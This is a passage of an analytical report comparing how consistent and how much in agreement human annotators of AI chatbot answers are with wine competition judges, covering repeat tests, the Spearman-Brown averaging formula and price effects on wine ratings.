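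The wine figures also have problems. State Fair scores, for example, cluster at 80 instead of following a bell curve. The judges also scored each wine separately, while the annotators could compare both answers side by side. The evidence is therefore too weak to show whether people choosing between AI answers are more or less consistent than wine judges, but it gives reason to doubt that they are as consistent as the best of the other professions.

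### Repeat tests on other kinds of text

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own repeat test. They recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, gave them four tasks with 50 items each, and repeated the tasks two weeks later. The 16 people who completed everything gave the same answer both times in 74.2 per cent of cases. In an earlier study of hate speech with a similar gap between rounds, Abercrombie and colleagues had found a figure of 74.5 per cent.

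| Task | Possible answers | Same answer after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 3 | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 3 | 72.6% |
| Does an expression such as "it" refer to anything? | 2 | 80.5% |

The number of possible answers affects these percentages. If people used all the answers equally often, they would match themselves by chance half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.49 for offensiveness and 0.59 for whether one sentence follows from another, so people were more consistent on the second task despite its lower percentage. They were therefore inconsistent about questions of language and logic as well as questions of taste. But the researchers picked items on which earlier annotators had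 disagreed, so a typical sample would probably give higher figures.

The 16 annotators differed little in consistency. The least consistent repeated 67.5 per cent of their answers and the most consistent 81.5 per cent. The standard deviation was 4.3 points, compared with the roughly 3 points that chance would have produced if all 16 had been equally consistent and judged 200 items each. As at the State Fair, there is little sign of a group of reliable judges whom an organiser could identify and keep.

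Abercrombie and colleagues hoped repeat tests would also help explain why annotators disagree with one another. If people disagree but each of them repeats their own answer, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or the annotators careless. About 15 per cent of the items fitted the first pattern, and 37 per cent fitted the second. Two language researchers then read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two often disagreed with each other, and their classifications had no clear relation to the patterns, so the experiment did not confirm this reasonable explanation of disagreement.

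Annotators agree with themselves less often when more time passes between the two judgments. Abercrombie and colleagues found two papers that had tested this. In one, annotators matched words between a text and its translation, and their consistency fell steadily as the interval grew from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, people rated items on a scale and became less consistent as the gap lengthened from minutes to days. Repeating an item within the same hour, the usual practice in the papers they reviewed, will therefore tend to overstate how stable a judgment is.

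Consistency also depends on which part of a task researchers measure. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The reader did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The reader had devised the seven functions, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the lower agreement. Many of the changes were small, with the reader often beginning the same function one step earlier or later. The study covers one person and an unusual task, but it suggests that people can agree with themselves about what a text contains while changing how they label it.

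Annotators may be able to repeat judgments of how similar two answers are more consistently than judgments of which is better. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high consistency when annotators rated the similarity of some pairs a second time, after a substantial delay and with the answers in reverse order. Annotators also gave identical answers the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. Those pairs were attention checks with an obvious correct score, whereas a choice between two good answers has no obvious correct response.

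*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. It could have provided the missing evidence on preferences if they had judged the same replies again, but they held new conversations with new models.

### Identical replies with very different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in data that others had collected. One source was PRISM, the earlier dataset that those 530 people had contributed to. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see.

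Ghafouri and colleagues searched for cases where one person had given clearly different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same message. They found 44 pairs of ratings at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 when it answered the message "Hello". The researchers then sorted the 44 pairs into four kinds:

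| Kind | What the annotator is doing | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Giving a score without having any real preference | 25 | The greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot, based on whatever seems important at that moment | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading the reply or misunderstanding the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
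| Genuine but unsettled preference | Caring about the issue without having settled on a view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of a non-attitude. In 1964, he reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave only weakly related answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion. A constructed preference contains more information than a non-attitude. The person who scored the Kanye West reply may have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another, and both reactions are sensible.

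Ghafouri and colleagues would treat the four kinds differently. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, redesign the questions that produce constructed preferences, and respond to artifacts by correcting the task or screening the annotators. They would keep genuine preferences for training, even unsettled ones.

The 44 pairs show which kinds of inconsistency exist, but they can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected only pairs with a gap of at least 15 points. Calculating a rate would require counting all the times someone scored the same reply twice, including the times when the scores were close. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this. The 25 non-attitudes therefore make up 57 per cent of the large discrepancies, not 57 per cent of annotations.

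The classification also depends on the researchers' own judgment. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar formulas as non-attitudes, and took this strong link between a case's content and its category as support for their scheme. But one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content, so greetings were likely to be classified as non-attitudes anyway. The individual examples are convincing, but the pattern across them is weaker evidence for the scheme than it appears.

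Some of the 44 pairs may not be repeats over time. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that participants rated two replies from the same model at each turn after the first, and a model that answers a short message twice can easily produce the same words. One pair concerns a reply to a thank-you message that refers to the user's investments. This is unlikely to have come up word for word in two separate conversations, so the two copies may well have been on the same screen. Four of the nine examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, a participant who moved it for one copy and ignored the other would produce such a pair through carelessness rather than a change of mind.

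A person's scores can also change a lot without changing which answer they prefer. Someone who rates everything 30 points higher on a good day will still prefer the same answer, and a preference label records only that choice. A person who scores the same greeting 10 one time and 100 another is giving numbers that mean little, but they may still choose consistently between a helpful answer and a poor one.

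### The same request in different words

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated an identical request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings that the same person gave to two requests with the same meaning. They identified three such pairs of requests, with 281 pairs of ratings. The two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent of these and within 15 points in 70.8 per cent.

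| Subject of the two requests | Average rating of each | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48 and 49 | 22.2% |
| Bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24.2% |

The averages help to explain the differences between the pairs. Almost everyone considered the questions about Goldman Sachs harmless, and ratings close to zero have little room to differ. For much the same reason, State Fair judges looked more consistent about wines they rejected. Individual ratings of the software requests changed a lot, but the averages were almost equal, so the increases and decreases mostly cancelled out, like random error. For the reactor requests, the average fell by 15 points from one wording to the other because many people's ratings moved in the same direction, which is a shared bias.

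The two reactor requests may not be quite equivalent. The one with the higher average mentions ignoring alarms, which may suggest more recklessness than the other's technical wording. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that deciding whether two requests mean the same thing requires interpretation. There is also no figure for how inconsistent these annotators would have been if they had judged an identical request twice. The 16.7 per cent therefore combines the effect of the wording with ordinary inconsistency, in unknown proportions.

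### When people do not notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if someone reversed their choice. The method comes from a psychology experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph, and the participants explained why they had chosen it. They noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call *choice blindness*.

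Wu had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. For half of the comparisons, a new page then showed one answer, labelled as the participant's choice, and asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants explicitly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91 per cent undetected, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

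One participant compared two answers to the question of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose the answer about the planet Venus, but the next page showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and cited its claim about brightness in the night sky.

The reasons these people wrote suggest that they did have real preferences. AI models compared each explanation with both answers, and Wu's team checked the results by hand. In 34.5 per cent of the swaps, the explanation matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though the page was showing the other one. Another 21 per cent of explanations drew on the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer example, and 35.5 per cent were too vague to trace to either. Many people apparently remembered something of their choice without realising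 that the page contradicted it.

Nine people who had raised no objection during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The figure of 91 per cent therefore measures how often people failed to object, and the share who failed to notice was lower. The page also showed only one answer, with no letter to identify it, so participants had to rely on their memory of a text they had just read. An annotator with both answers still on the screen might catch more swaps.

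Most importantly, a participant could miss all four swaps and still make every choice the same way a week later. Noticing a swap requires remembering the original choice, but repeating a choice only requires finding the same answer better after reading both again. In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the answers, and the preference label is already in the data before anyone asks for a reason.

A repeat test after a swap would not reliably show how consistent annotators are either, because the swap itself can change what people prefer. Wu cites an experiment with faces in which the manipulated choices influenced later ones. Wu lists a repeat test without a swap as future work.

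## Agreement between judges and the gain from averaging

Wine competitions use several judges because any one of them may be wrong, and some AI developers have several annotators label the same answers for the same reason. If the judges' errors are random, averaging the scores partly cancels them. How much averaging helps depends on how closely the judges agree and why they disagree.

### Agreement between wine judges

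In Ashton's review of experienced wine judges, two judges' scores for the same wines correlated at 0.34 on average, compared with 0.50 for one judge's repeat scores. By the conversion used for repeat scores, a correlation of 0.34 means that two judges would prefer the same wine from a pair about 61 per cent of the time.

The two averages also give a breakdown of the variation in a single judge's scores, though a rough one, because Ashton averaged over different studies. A repeat correlation of 0.50 implies that half of the variation is random error. Another 34 per cent comes from differences between the wines that other judges also respond to. The remaining 16 per cent is personal taste, which a judge repeats but colleagues do not share. These shares suggest that wine judges disagree mainly because their scores are erratic, and less because they like different wines.

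At the 2019 California State Fair, many pairs of judges agreed more closely than Ashton's average. Bodington found that their correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, which is equivalent to two judges preferring the same wine in 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons. Some of this agreement may come from the judges' forms rather than the taste of the wine. The forms give details such as alcohol and residual sugar, so two judges who dislike sweet wines may both expect little from a sweet wine before they taste it.

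Agreement between competitions was much weaker. In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, Hodgson (2009) compared the awards that the same wines won at different competitions and found a mean correlation of 0.11. Of the wines entered in more than three competitions, 1,142 won at least one gold medal, and 957 of these (84 per cent) won nothing in at least one other competition.

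The 84 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because a gold-medal wine entered in four competitions has three other chances to win nothing. If each of the other three gave such a wine no award 45 per cent of the time, 83 per cent of these wines would win nothing at least once (1 − 0.55³). For wines with more entries, a lower rejection rate would produce the same result. The correlation does not depend on the number of entries in this way, so it is better evidence that a gold medal at one competition is a poor guide to the next. The correlation is also surprisingly low, since each award already combines several judges' opinions.

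### Agreement about AI answers

The best-known figures for preference labels date from 2022. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators on about 63 per cent of choices between answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another on 72 to 77 per cent of comparisons, and those who supplied the training data agreed on roughly 73 per cent. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists the Anthropic figure alongside 73 to 77 per cent for text summaries and 60 per cent for music.

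*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers report agreement, points out that the InstructGPT figures include no correction for chance. If annotators choose each side equally often and cannot declare a tie, 63 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.26, and 73 per cent to 0.46.

More recent studies show how much the agreement rate depends on the procedure. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three annotators with doctoral-level training rank long research reports by AI systems. The annotators agreed 63 per cent of the time at first, and about 85 per cent after discussing the cases on which they differed. The researchers discarded any case the annotators still disagreed on.

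The starting figure is better than a comparison with Anthropic's 63 per cent suggests. More than half of the tasks in the finished collection involved three or four reports, and two people who rank three reports at random will agree on the order only one time in six. The reports were also hard to rank, because the researchers had matched them for length and excluded sets with large differences in quality scores. However, the 85 per cent, like State Fair scores after a panel's discussion, does not measure independent agreement, because an annotator who gives way to a more confident colleague raises the agreement rate even if the colleague is wrong.

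In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) avoided this problem by comparing the preferences of people who had not talked to each other. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers assessed each group of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

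Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on 53 per cent of choices, barely more than if they had tossed coins. Afterwards, they agreed on 49 per cent. Agreement rose only among researchers who described themselves as strongly confident, from 59 to 68 per cent, and with about 70 comparisons in each group, this rise could be due to chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only strongly confident choices between proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate 77 per cent agreement for the remaining 92 pairs.

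That estimate simulates a procedure in which different researchers may score the two proposals in a pair, so some of the disagreement may come from one person scoring more harshly than another. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. The ten researchers agreed hardly at all or fairly well, depending on which pairs Baig and colleagues counted.

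Better instructions can also raise agreement. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) asked three annotators whether AI answers about images were correct. In early trials, all three agreed in 61 per cent of cases. Some annotators had objected to details that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, all three agreed in 75 per cent of cases. For comparisons between two answers, the rate of what they call non-disagreement rose from 63 to 75 per cent.

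Unanimity among three annotators is a stricter test than agreement between two. When three annotators answer a yes-or-no question and split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees. Average agreement between two annotators is therefore the share of unanimous answers plus a third of the rest, which comes to 74 per cent before the change and 83 per cent after it.

| What people judged | Agreement between two judges |
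|---|---|
| Wines, at two different competitions (Hodgson) | 54% (calculated) |
| Wines, average in Ashton's review | 61% (calculated) |
| AI answers, Anthropic's researchers and annotators | 63% |
| AI answers, InstructGPT annotators | about 73% |
| AI research reports, Liu and colleagues | 63%, then about 85% after discussion |
| Correctness of answers about images, Yasunaga and colleagues | 74%, then 83% with better instructions (calculated) |
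| AI safety proposals, Baig and colleagues | 53%, then 77% for selected pairs after discussion |

Wine judges come near the bottom of this table, but the items differ too much to rank the judges. For example, the InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another more often than participants in the memory study agreed with themselves (68 per cent). If both groups had judged the same pairs under the same conditions, this should happen only by luck, because a person's random errors reduce agreement with others at least as much as agreement with themselves. The InstructGPT comparisons were presumably easier, or the way ties were counted explains the difference.

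### Why people disagree

Two annotators may choose different answers because one made a random error, because they have different tastes, or because they understood the task differently. Having each annotator compare the same answers again can help separate random error from taste. Misunderstandings may persist the second time, but clearer instructions should reduce them.

*Diverging Preferences* examines disagreement in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Annotators preferred different answers, and at least one of them felt strongly about it, in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa was 0.27 and 0.39 respectively. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes, often more than one for the same pair. The most common were:

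| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors that people missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

One person asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer went through the factors to consider in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the recipient. An annotator could prefer either answer without making a mistake, since some people want the factors and others want a quick reply. Another user told a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other imitated its command prompt. Here the annotators may have had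 the same taste but different ideas of what the user wanted.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than from errors. Their examples are persuasive, but reading the answers cannot show whether the annotators would have repeated their choices. Suppose all four annotators have the same stable preference and each picks the other answer by mistake 10 per cent of the time. The four will then disagree on 34 per cent of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), close to the 39 per cent in MultiPref. A reader could find a difference in length or formatting in many of those pairs and mistake it for the cause of the disagreement.

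This calculation probably exaggerates the role of random error. The study left out pairs on which nobody had a strong preference, and people presumably make fewer mistakes when one answer seems much better. In 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, which is harder to explain by inattention. But only a repeat test could measure how much of the disagreement is taste. In Abercrombie and colleagues' test on other language tasks, annotators contradicting themselves was more common than annotators steadily disagreeing with each other.

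The discussions that Baig and colleagues recorded provide more direct evidence, because the researchers explained their choices to each other. An AI model summarised 129 disagreements and sorted them by their main cause. In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread a proposal, an error that rereading might correct. Confusing text accounted for 6 per cent, and uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer the original question for another 5 per cent. In 21 per cent, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

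In the largest group, 23 per cent of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new problems. These disagreements do not fit neatly under error, taste or instructions. An experiment might eventually prove one researcher right, so they are not simply a matter of taste, but they are not random either, since each researcher would probably give the same opinion the next day. In another 9 per cent of cases, one researcher did not know of relevant earlier work, which a colleague could point out in a discussion.

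### Experts and ordinary annotators

Using specialists instead of people recruited online may not produce close agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found little agreement among three psychiatrists who rated 360 AI answers about mental health, even though they had similar training and used a rubric that the researchers had calibrated beforehand. Intraclass correlations, which here compare different judges' ratings rather than one judge's repeated ratings, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight aspects of the answers. The researchers took 0.40 as the lowest acceptable value.

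The psychiatrists disagreed systematically because each rated the answers according to a different, coherent clinical philosophy. Specialist training can therefore make people more consistent with their own principles without making them agree more with one another. If two psychiatrists disagree about an answer for considered reasons, replacing them with more careful ones would not remove the disagreement.

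In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, ordinary Americans recruited through Prolific at $12 an hour agreed with one another about as much as the psychiatrists did. The intraclass correlation for a single rating of a written chatbot reply was 0.24, inside the psychiatrists' range. Psychiatrists may still be better than online raters at judging advice on mental health. The replies in the Prolific study were on harmless everyday subjects and may have differed more in quality, which would raise the correlation. In a fair comparison, both groups would rate the same replies under the same instructions.

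The other studies with highly qualified judges do not suggest that expertise guarantees agreement either. Agreement started at 63 per cent among the doctoral-level annotators in *DeepResearch RewardBench* and at 53 per cent among the AI safety researchers in *TASTE*. Yasunaga and colleagues offered experts $250 an hour and still needed several rounds of trials to get the instructions right.

Agreement can be much higher when the question has a more definite answer. *Measurement Without Validity* describes an audit of 812 test tasks for AI agents that use websites. Two people independently checked whether each task was ambiguous and assigned it to a category, and their kappa was 0.83. The question therefore seems to matter at least as much as the judges' qualifications, although a developer will still need specialists for questions that others cannot understand.

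### How much averaging helps

The usual way to predict the gain from adding judges is a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. It assumes that each score has two parts, one that all judges share and an error that is independent of everyone else's. Let R be the shared part's proportion of the variance in one judge's scores, which is also the correlation between two judges. Averaging the scores of k judges leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the variance of the errors by k. The shared part's proportion of the variance in the average, R_k, is therefore

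R_k = R / (R + (1 − R)/k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

R_k is also the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of the same size. Starting from Ashton's 0.34, the formula gives:

| Judges | Expected correlation between two panels' averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.78 |
| 18 | 0.90 |

The first few judges help most. Going from one judge to three raises the correlation by 0.27, while going from seven to eighteen adds only 0.12. These figures make the OIV's recommended jury of seven a reasonable compromise, if the judges score independently, as its rules require.

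The formula can also predict how closely a panel's average scores would match if it judged the same wines again. In one panel of six judges, the individual judges' repeat scores correlated at 0.53 on average. If all six share one underlying ranking of the wines, the formula predicts a repeat correlation of 0.87 for their average (6 × 0.53 / (1 + 5 × 0.53)), and the observed correlation was 0.90. If the judges also had stable tastes of their own, and agreed with one another only as much as Ashton's average of 0.34, the prediction would fall to about 0.83. The result therefore fits a panel whose judges largely share the same view of the wines, though a single panel is weak evidence.

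The study by Broukhim and colleagues provides similar figures for AI answers. They took 100 exchanges from the PRISM dataset, each with two chatbot replies. Some participants read the replies, and others heard a computer voice read them aloud. Participants rated each reply on the same hidden scale as in PRISM. An attention check paired a sensible reply with a nonsensical one, and 94 people passed it. Each reply received about nine ratings in each format.

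| Format | One rater | About nine raters |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Audio | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The difference between text and audio could be due to chance. For either format, Broukhim and colleagues recommend three or four raters for moderate reliability and about nine for good reliability, which multiplies the cost of annotation by the same number. They calculated the nine-rater figures from the same estimates of variation as the one-rater figures, so the two had to be consistent, and the nine-rater figures are not an independent check on the formula as the wine panel's 0.90 is.

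These figures also describe agreement about individual replies across all 100 exchanges. People may agree that a reply to one question is excellent and a reply to another is poor, but still disagree about which of two similar replies to the same question is better. The figure of 0.74 may therefore overstate how reliably nine raters can identify the better reply in a pair.

Extra annotators are most useful when the choice is difficult. Broukhim and colleagues had AI models rate the same replies as a human panel and grouped the exchanges by the gap between the AI scores. A single human rating picked the same winner as the whole panel in 76 to 78 per cent of exchanges where the gap was widest, but in only 49 to 52 per cent where it was narrowest. The researchers suggest using two raters when the AI scores are far apart and three otherwise, which would save a third of the cost on the easier exchanges.

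Baig and colleagues found no gain from averaging two researchers' scores from before their discussion. A strongly confident researcher's preferences matched those of an outside researcher 59 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent when that researcher's scores were averaged with the discussion partner's. They took this as a sign that discussion contributes something averaging does not. But under the formula's assumptions, averaging should raise agreement only from 59 to about 61 per cent, because the outside researcher's opinion is still a single noisy one. The figure for the average comes from 44 comparisons, which are too few to detect so small a change.

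Hodgson's comparison of competitions fits the formula badly. If two judges' scores correlate at 0.34, the averages of two panels of four should correlate at about 0.67, but the awards of different competitions correlated at only 0.11. Medals are coarser than scores, which would lower the correlation somewhat. Producers may enter their best wines in several competitions, which would also lower the correlation because wines of similar quality are harder to rank.

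Shared conditions may explain some of the remaining gap. Judges on one panel often drink from the same bottle, see the same details on their forms and taste the wines in the same order. Any of these that affects their scores tends to shift them all in the same direction. This looks like agreement about the wine, but it disappears at another competition with a different bottle and a different order. The correlation between judges on one panel could therefore exaggerate both their agreement about quality and the benefit of adding more judges.

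### What averaging cannot repair

Suppose 0.10 of the 0.34 came from the judges' tasting order and only 0.24 from the wines' quality. With enough judges, the formula would still give a reliability close to 1, but the average's correlation with quality would never exceed the square root of 0.24/0.34, or about 0.84. If a very large panel tasted the wines again in the same order, it would produce almost the same ranking, including the mistakes caused by the order.

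Tasting order affects wine judges. Bodington cites experiments from the 1950s in which tasters favoured the wines they tried first, and a later study in which knowledgeable tasters were more prone than novices to favour the first and last wines. In Pucilowski's experience, however, judges at the State Fair tended to mark first wines down. The direction of the effect may depend on the setting, but averaging will not remove the effect if everyone on a panel tastes in the same order.

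In the 1976 contest known as the Judgment of Paris, the combined scores of nine French judges put a California red first among the reds and a California white first among the whites. The judges rated the wines one after another. Bodington notes that the organisers never disclosed the order, so nobody can tell how much it influenced the result.

Organisers can deal with this kind of bias by changing the order from judge to judge. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, participants saw or heard two replies in turn and tended to rate the second more favourably. The researchers varied which reply came first, so this advantage largely cancelled out in the average. The order still affected individual choices, and most preference datasets have only one choice per pair.

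Habits that judges share in using a scale are harder to average out. Bodington and a colleague examined 8,400 scores from a Portuguese competition that followed OIV rules and found unusually many just below the medal thresholds. If several judges score a wine just below a threshold for the same reason, their average will be just below it too, and adding judges with the same habit won't reveal how good they thought the wine was.

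Averaging also hides differences in taste. If half the annotators want the 356-word answer about necklaces and half want the short one, the average is a tie, even if nobody thinks the two answers are equally good. A majority vote also loses information, because a three-to-one split produces the same label as a unanimous choice. More annotators would give a more accurate estimate of how many people prefer each answer, but they would not make one answer right for everybody. Averaging the psychiatrists' judgments could even produce a compromise between clinical approaches that none of them would recommend.

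Preferences can also depend on whether people read or hear the replies. Broukhim and colleagues compared readers' and listeners' average ratings, each from about nine people, and found that the two groups favoured the same reply in only 53 of 100 exchanges. Some of this disagreement may be random error that averaging nine ratings did not remove, since many of the replies were probably close in quality.

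Random error cannot easily explain the whole difference between readers and listeners, however. In the 40 exchanges that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, the two groups favoured different replies 68 per cent of the time. Chance alone would make them differ about half the time, and 68 per cent is only just outside the margin of error for 40 exchanges. In the 60 exchanges that made sense on their own, the groups differed 35 per cent of the time. They may have been judging by different criteria, since readers' written comments mentioned detail more often and listeners' comments more often mentioned helping the user. Adding readers would give a steadier estimate of what readers prefer, but it would not show what listeners prefer.

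## What price and origin do to wine ratings

A price tag or a place name can bias tasters in the same direction. To measure this bias, researchers serve the same wine with different stated prices or origins, for example once as a $10 wine and once as a $90 wine. A consistent difference in ratings must come from what the tasters were told. Researchers can use the same method to test how an author's name affects ratings of a text.

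If one taster gives the "$90" glass 5 points more than the "$10" glass, that doesn't show that price affected the rating, because State Fair judges' repeat scores typically differed by that much without any label. With 100 tasters, chance would typically move the average difference only half a point from zero. Serving the wine once with no label would also show whether the high price raised the rating or the low price lowered it.

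### The same wine at $10 and $90

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008), in *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, scanned the brains of 20 volunteers as they drank. The volunteers believed they were tasting five Cabernet Sauvignons at five prices, but there were only three wines:

| Wine | Real price | Prices shown |
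|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $5 and $45 |
| 2 | $90 | $10 and $90 |
| 3 | $35 | $35 |

A pump delivered the wine to each volunteer's mouth because the scanner requires people to lie very still. According to NEJM Clinician's *or, at least, wines by their price tags*, the researchers told the volunteers, as a cover story, that the study was about how the timing of a sample affects its flavour.

Ratings rose with the stated price, even for the same wine. According to The Economist's *Hitting the spot* (2008), volunteers rated a $90 wine less than half as good when told it cost $10 as when told its real price. That ratio depends on where the rating scale starts, so it is only a rough measure of the effect. When the volunteers later tasted all five samples again without prices, they liked the cheapest wine best, and their ratings no longer differed between two servings of the same wine.

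The scanner recorded changes in blood flow, which indicate brain activity. The medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, was more active when the stated price was higher. Earlier research had linked this area to pleasant experiences, so the price may have changed what people felt as well as what they reported. But in Caltech's *Price tag can change the way people experience wine, study shows* (2008), Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, called the brain activity "the only hard finding of the paper" and said there was no hard evidence that people had truly enjoyed the wine more. The area might also respond when people only expect or judge something to be good, and researchers could not distinguish this from pleasure with a scan.

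Marginal Revolution's *Wining about Neuroeconomics* (2008) questioned why researchers don't just ask people which wine they like best. The objection is fair if the aim is to find out whether price changes ratings, because the ratings are enough to show that. Brain scans matter only for the harder question of whether price changes the experience.

In *How context alters value* (2017), Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 people, who each took more than 100 sips of 1.25 millilitres. The same wines got an average rating of 4.19 when the screen showed €3 and 5.21 when it showed €18. It made no difference whether the participants had to pay for the wine.

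The gap of about one point is smaller than the random variation in a single rating. After allowing for the wine, the price and the order of the sips, ratings still had a standard deviation of 1.74 points. If these errors follow a bell curve and a taster prefers whichever of two sips gets the higher rating, the taster would choose the "€18" sip over the same wine at "€3" about 66 per cent of the time, rather than 50 per cent. Putting the higher price on the less-liked wine could therefore hide a real difference that tasters would otherwise notice in about two comparisons out of three.

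Schmidt and colleagues also tested whether brain activity could explain the effect of price on ratings. Activity in three areas was higher when the price was higher, and sips that produced more activity got better ratings even at the same price. This activity explained only part of the effect, because price still influenced ratings after the researchers controlled for the activity. The result makes it less likely that people only adjusted their answers at the end, but that conclusion depends on what activity in those areas means.

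### True and false prices at a public tasting

*Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of price in a more natural setting than a scanner, where people drink through a tube. At a public event at the University of Basel, 140 visitors tasted three Italian reds from ordinary glasses. Each visitor tasted every wine twice in random order, once without a price and once with one. For the cheapest wine, about half saw the true price of 10 francs and the rest saw 40 francs. For the most expensive wine, they saw either the true price of 65 francs or a false price of 16. The visitors rated pleasantness and intensity of taste from 1 to 6.

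| Real price | Pleasantness, no price | Pleasantness, true price | Pleasantness, false price | Intensity, no price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 francs | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.04 (shown as 40) | 2.73 |
| 32 francs | 2.68 | 2.66 | not tested | 3.22 |
| 65 francs | 2.36 | 2.60 | 2.36 (shown as 16) | 3.72 |

When tasters weren't told the prices, the differences between the wines' pleasantness ratings were small enough to be due to chance. Raising the stated price of the cheap wine from 10 to 40 francs raised its rating by 0.51 points, about a third of the standard deviation of people's ratings. The false price put it ahead of the 32-franc wine. The expensive wine's rating was 0.24 points lower with a false low price, but that difference could be due to chance.

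The evidence for the increase is not strong. Werner and colleagues report a probability of 0.02 that chance alone would produce it, but this counts only changes in the direction they had predicted. Counting changes in either direction gives about 0.05. They also ran many tests without correcting for how many they ran, and they encourage others to repeat the study.

The results also don't rule out harm from a low price. With about 70 people seeing each price, the margin of error is roughly half a point, so the low price may have hurt the expensive wine's ratings as much as the high price helped the cheap one's. A more informative test, which combines the two false prices, found that the higher price raised ratings by a little under 0.4 points on average. Chance alone would produce an effect this large about 3 per cent of the time.

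Intensity ratings followed the real price instead. Visitors rated the expensive wine the most intense whether they saw a true price, a false price or none, and the false prices changed intensity ratings by less than a quarter of a point. Seeing a price may therefore affect how much people like a wine more than what they notice in it. However, Werner and colleagues used only three wines, so the match could be a coincidence. The glasses were also transparent, so a darker wine may have seemed more intense.

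The price effect was smaller here than in the scanner experiments. Werner and colleagues suggest that smells, colours and noise competed for the visitors' attention, while people in a scanner had little but the price to go on. They did not ask whether anyone had noticed tasting the same wine twice, but other evidence suggests that few people would. Masset reports three experiments, each with 24 to 34 non-professional tasters, in which participants could not tell that some of their five wines were identical.

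### Whether a high price helps more than a low price hurts

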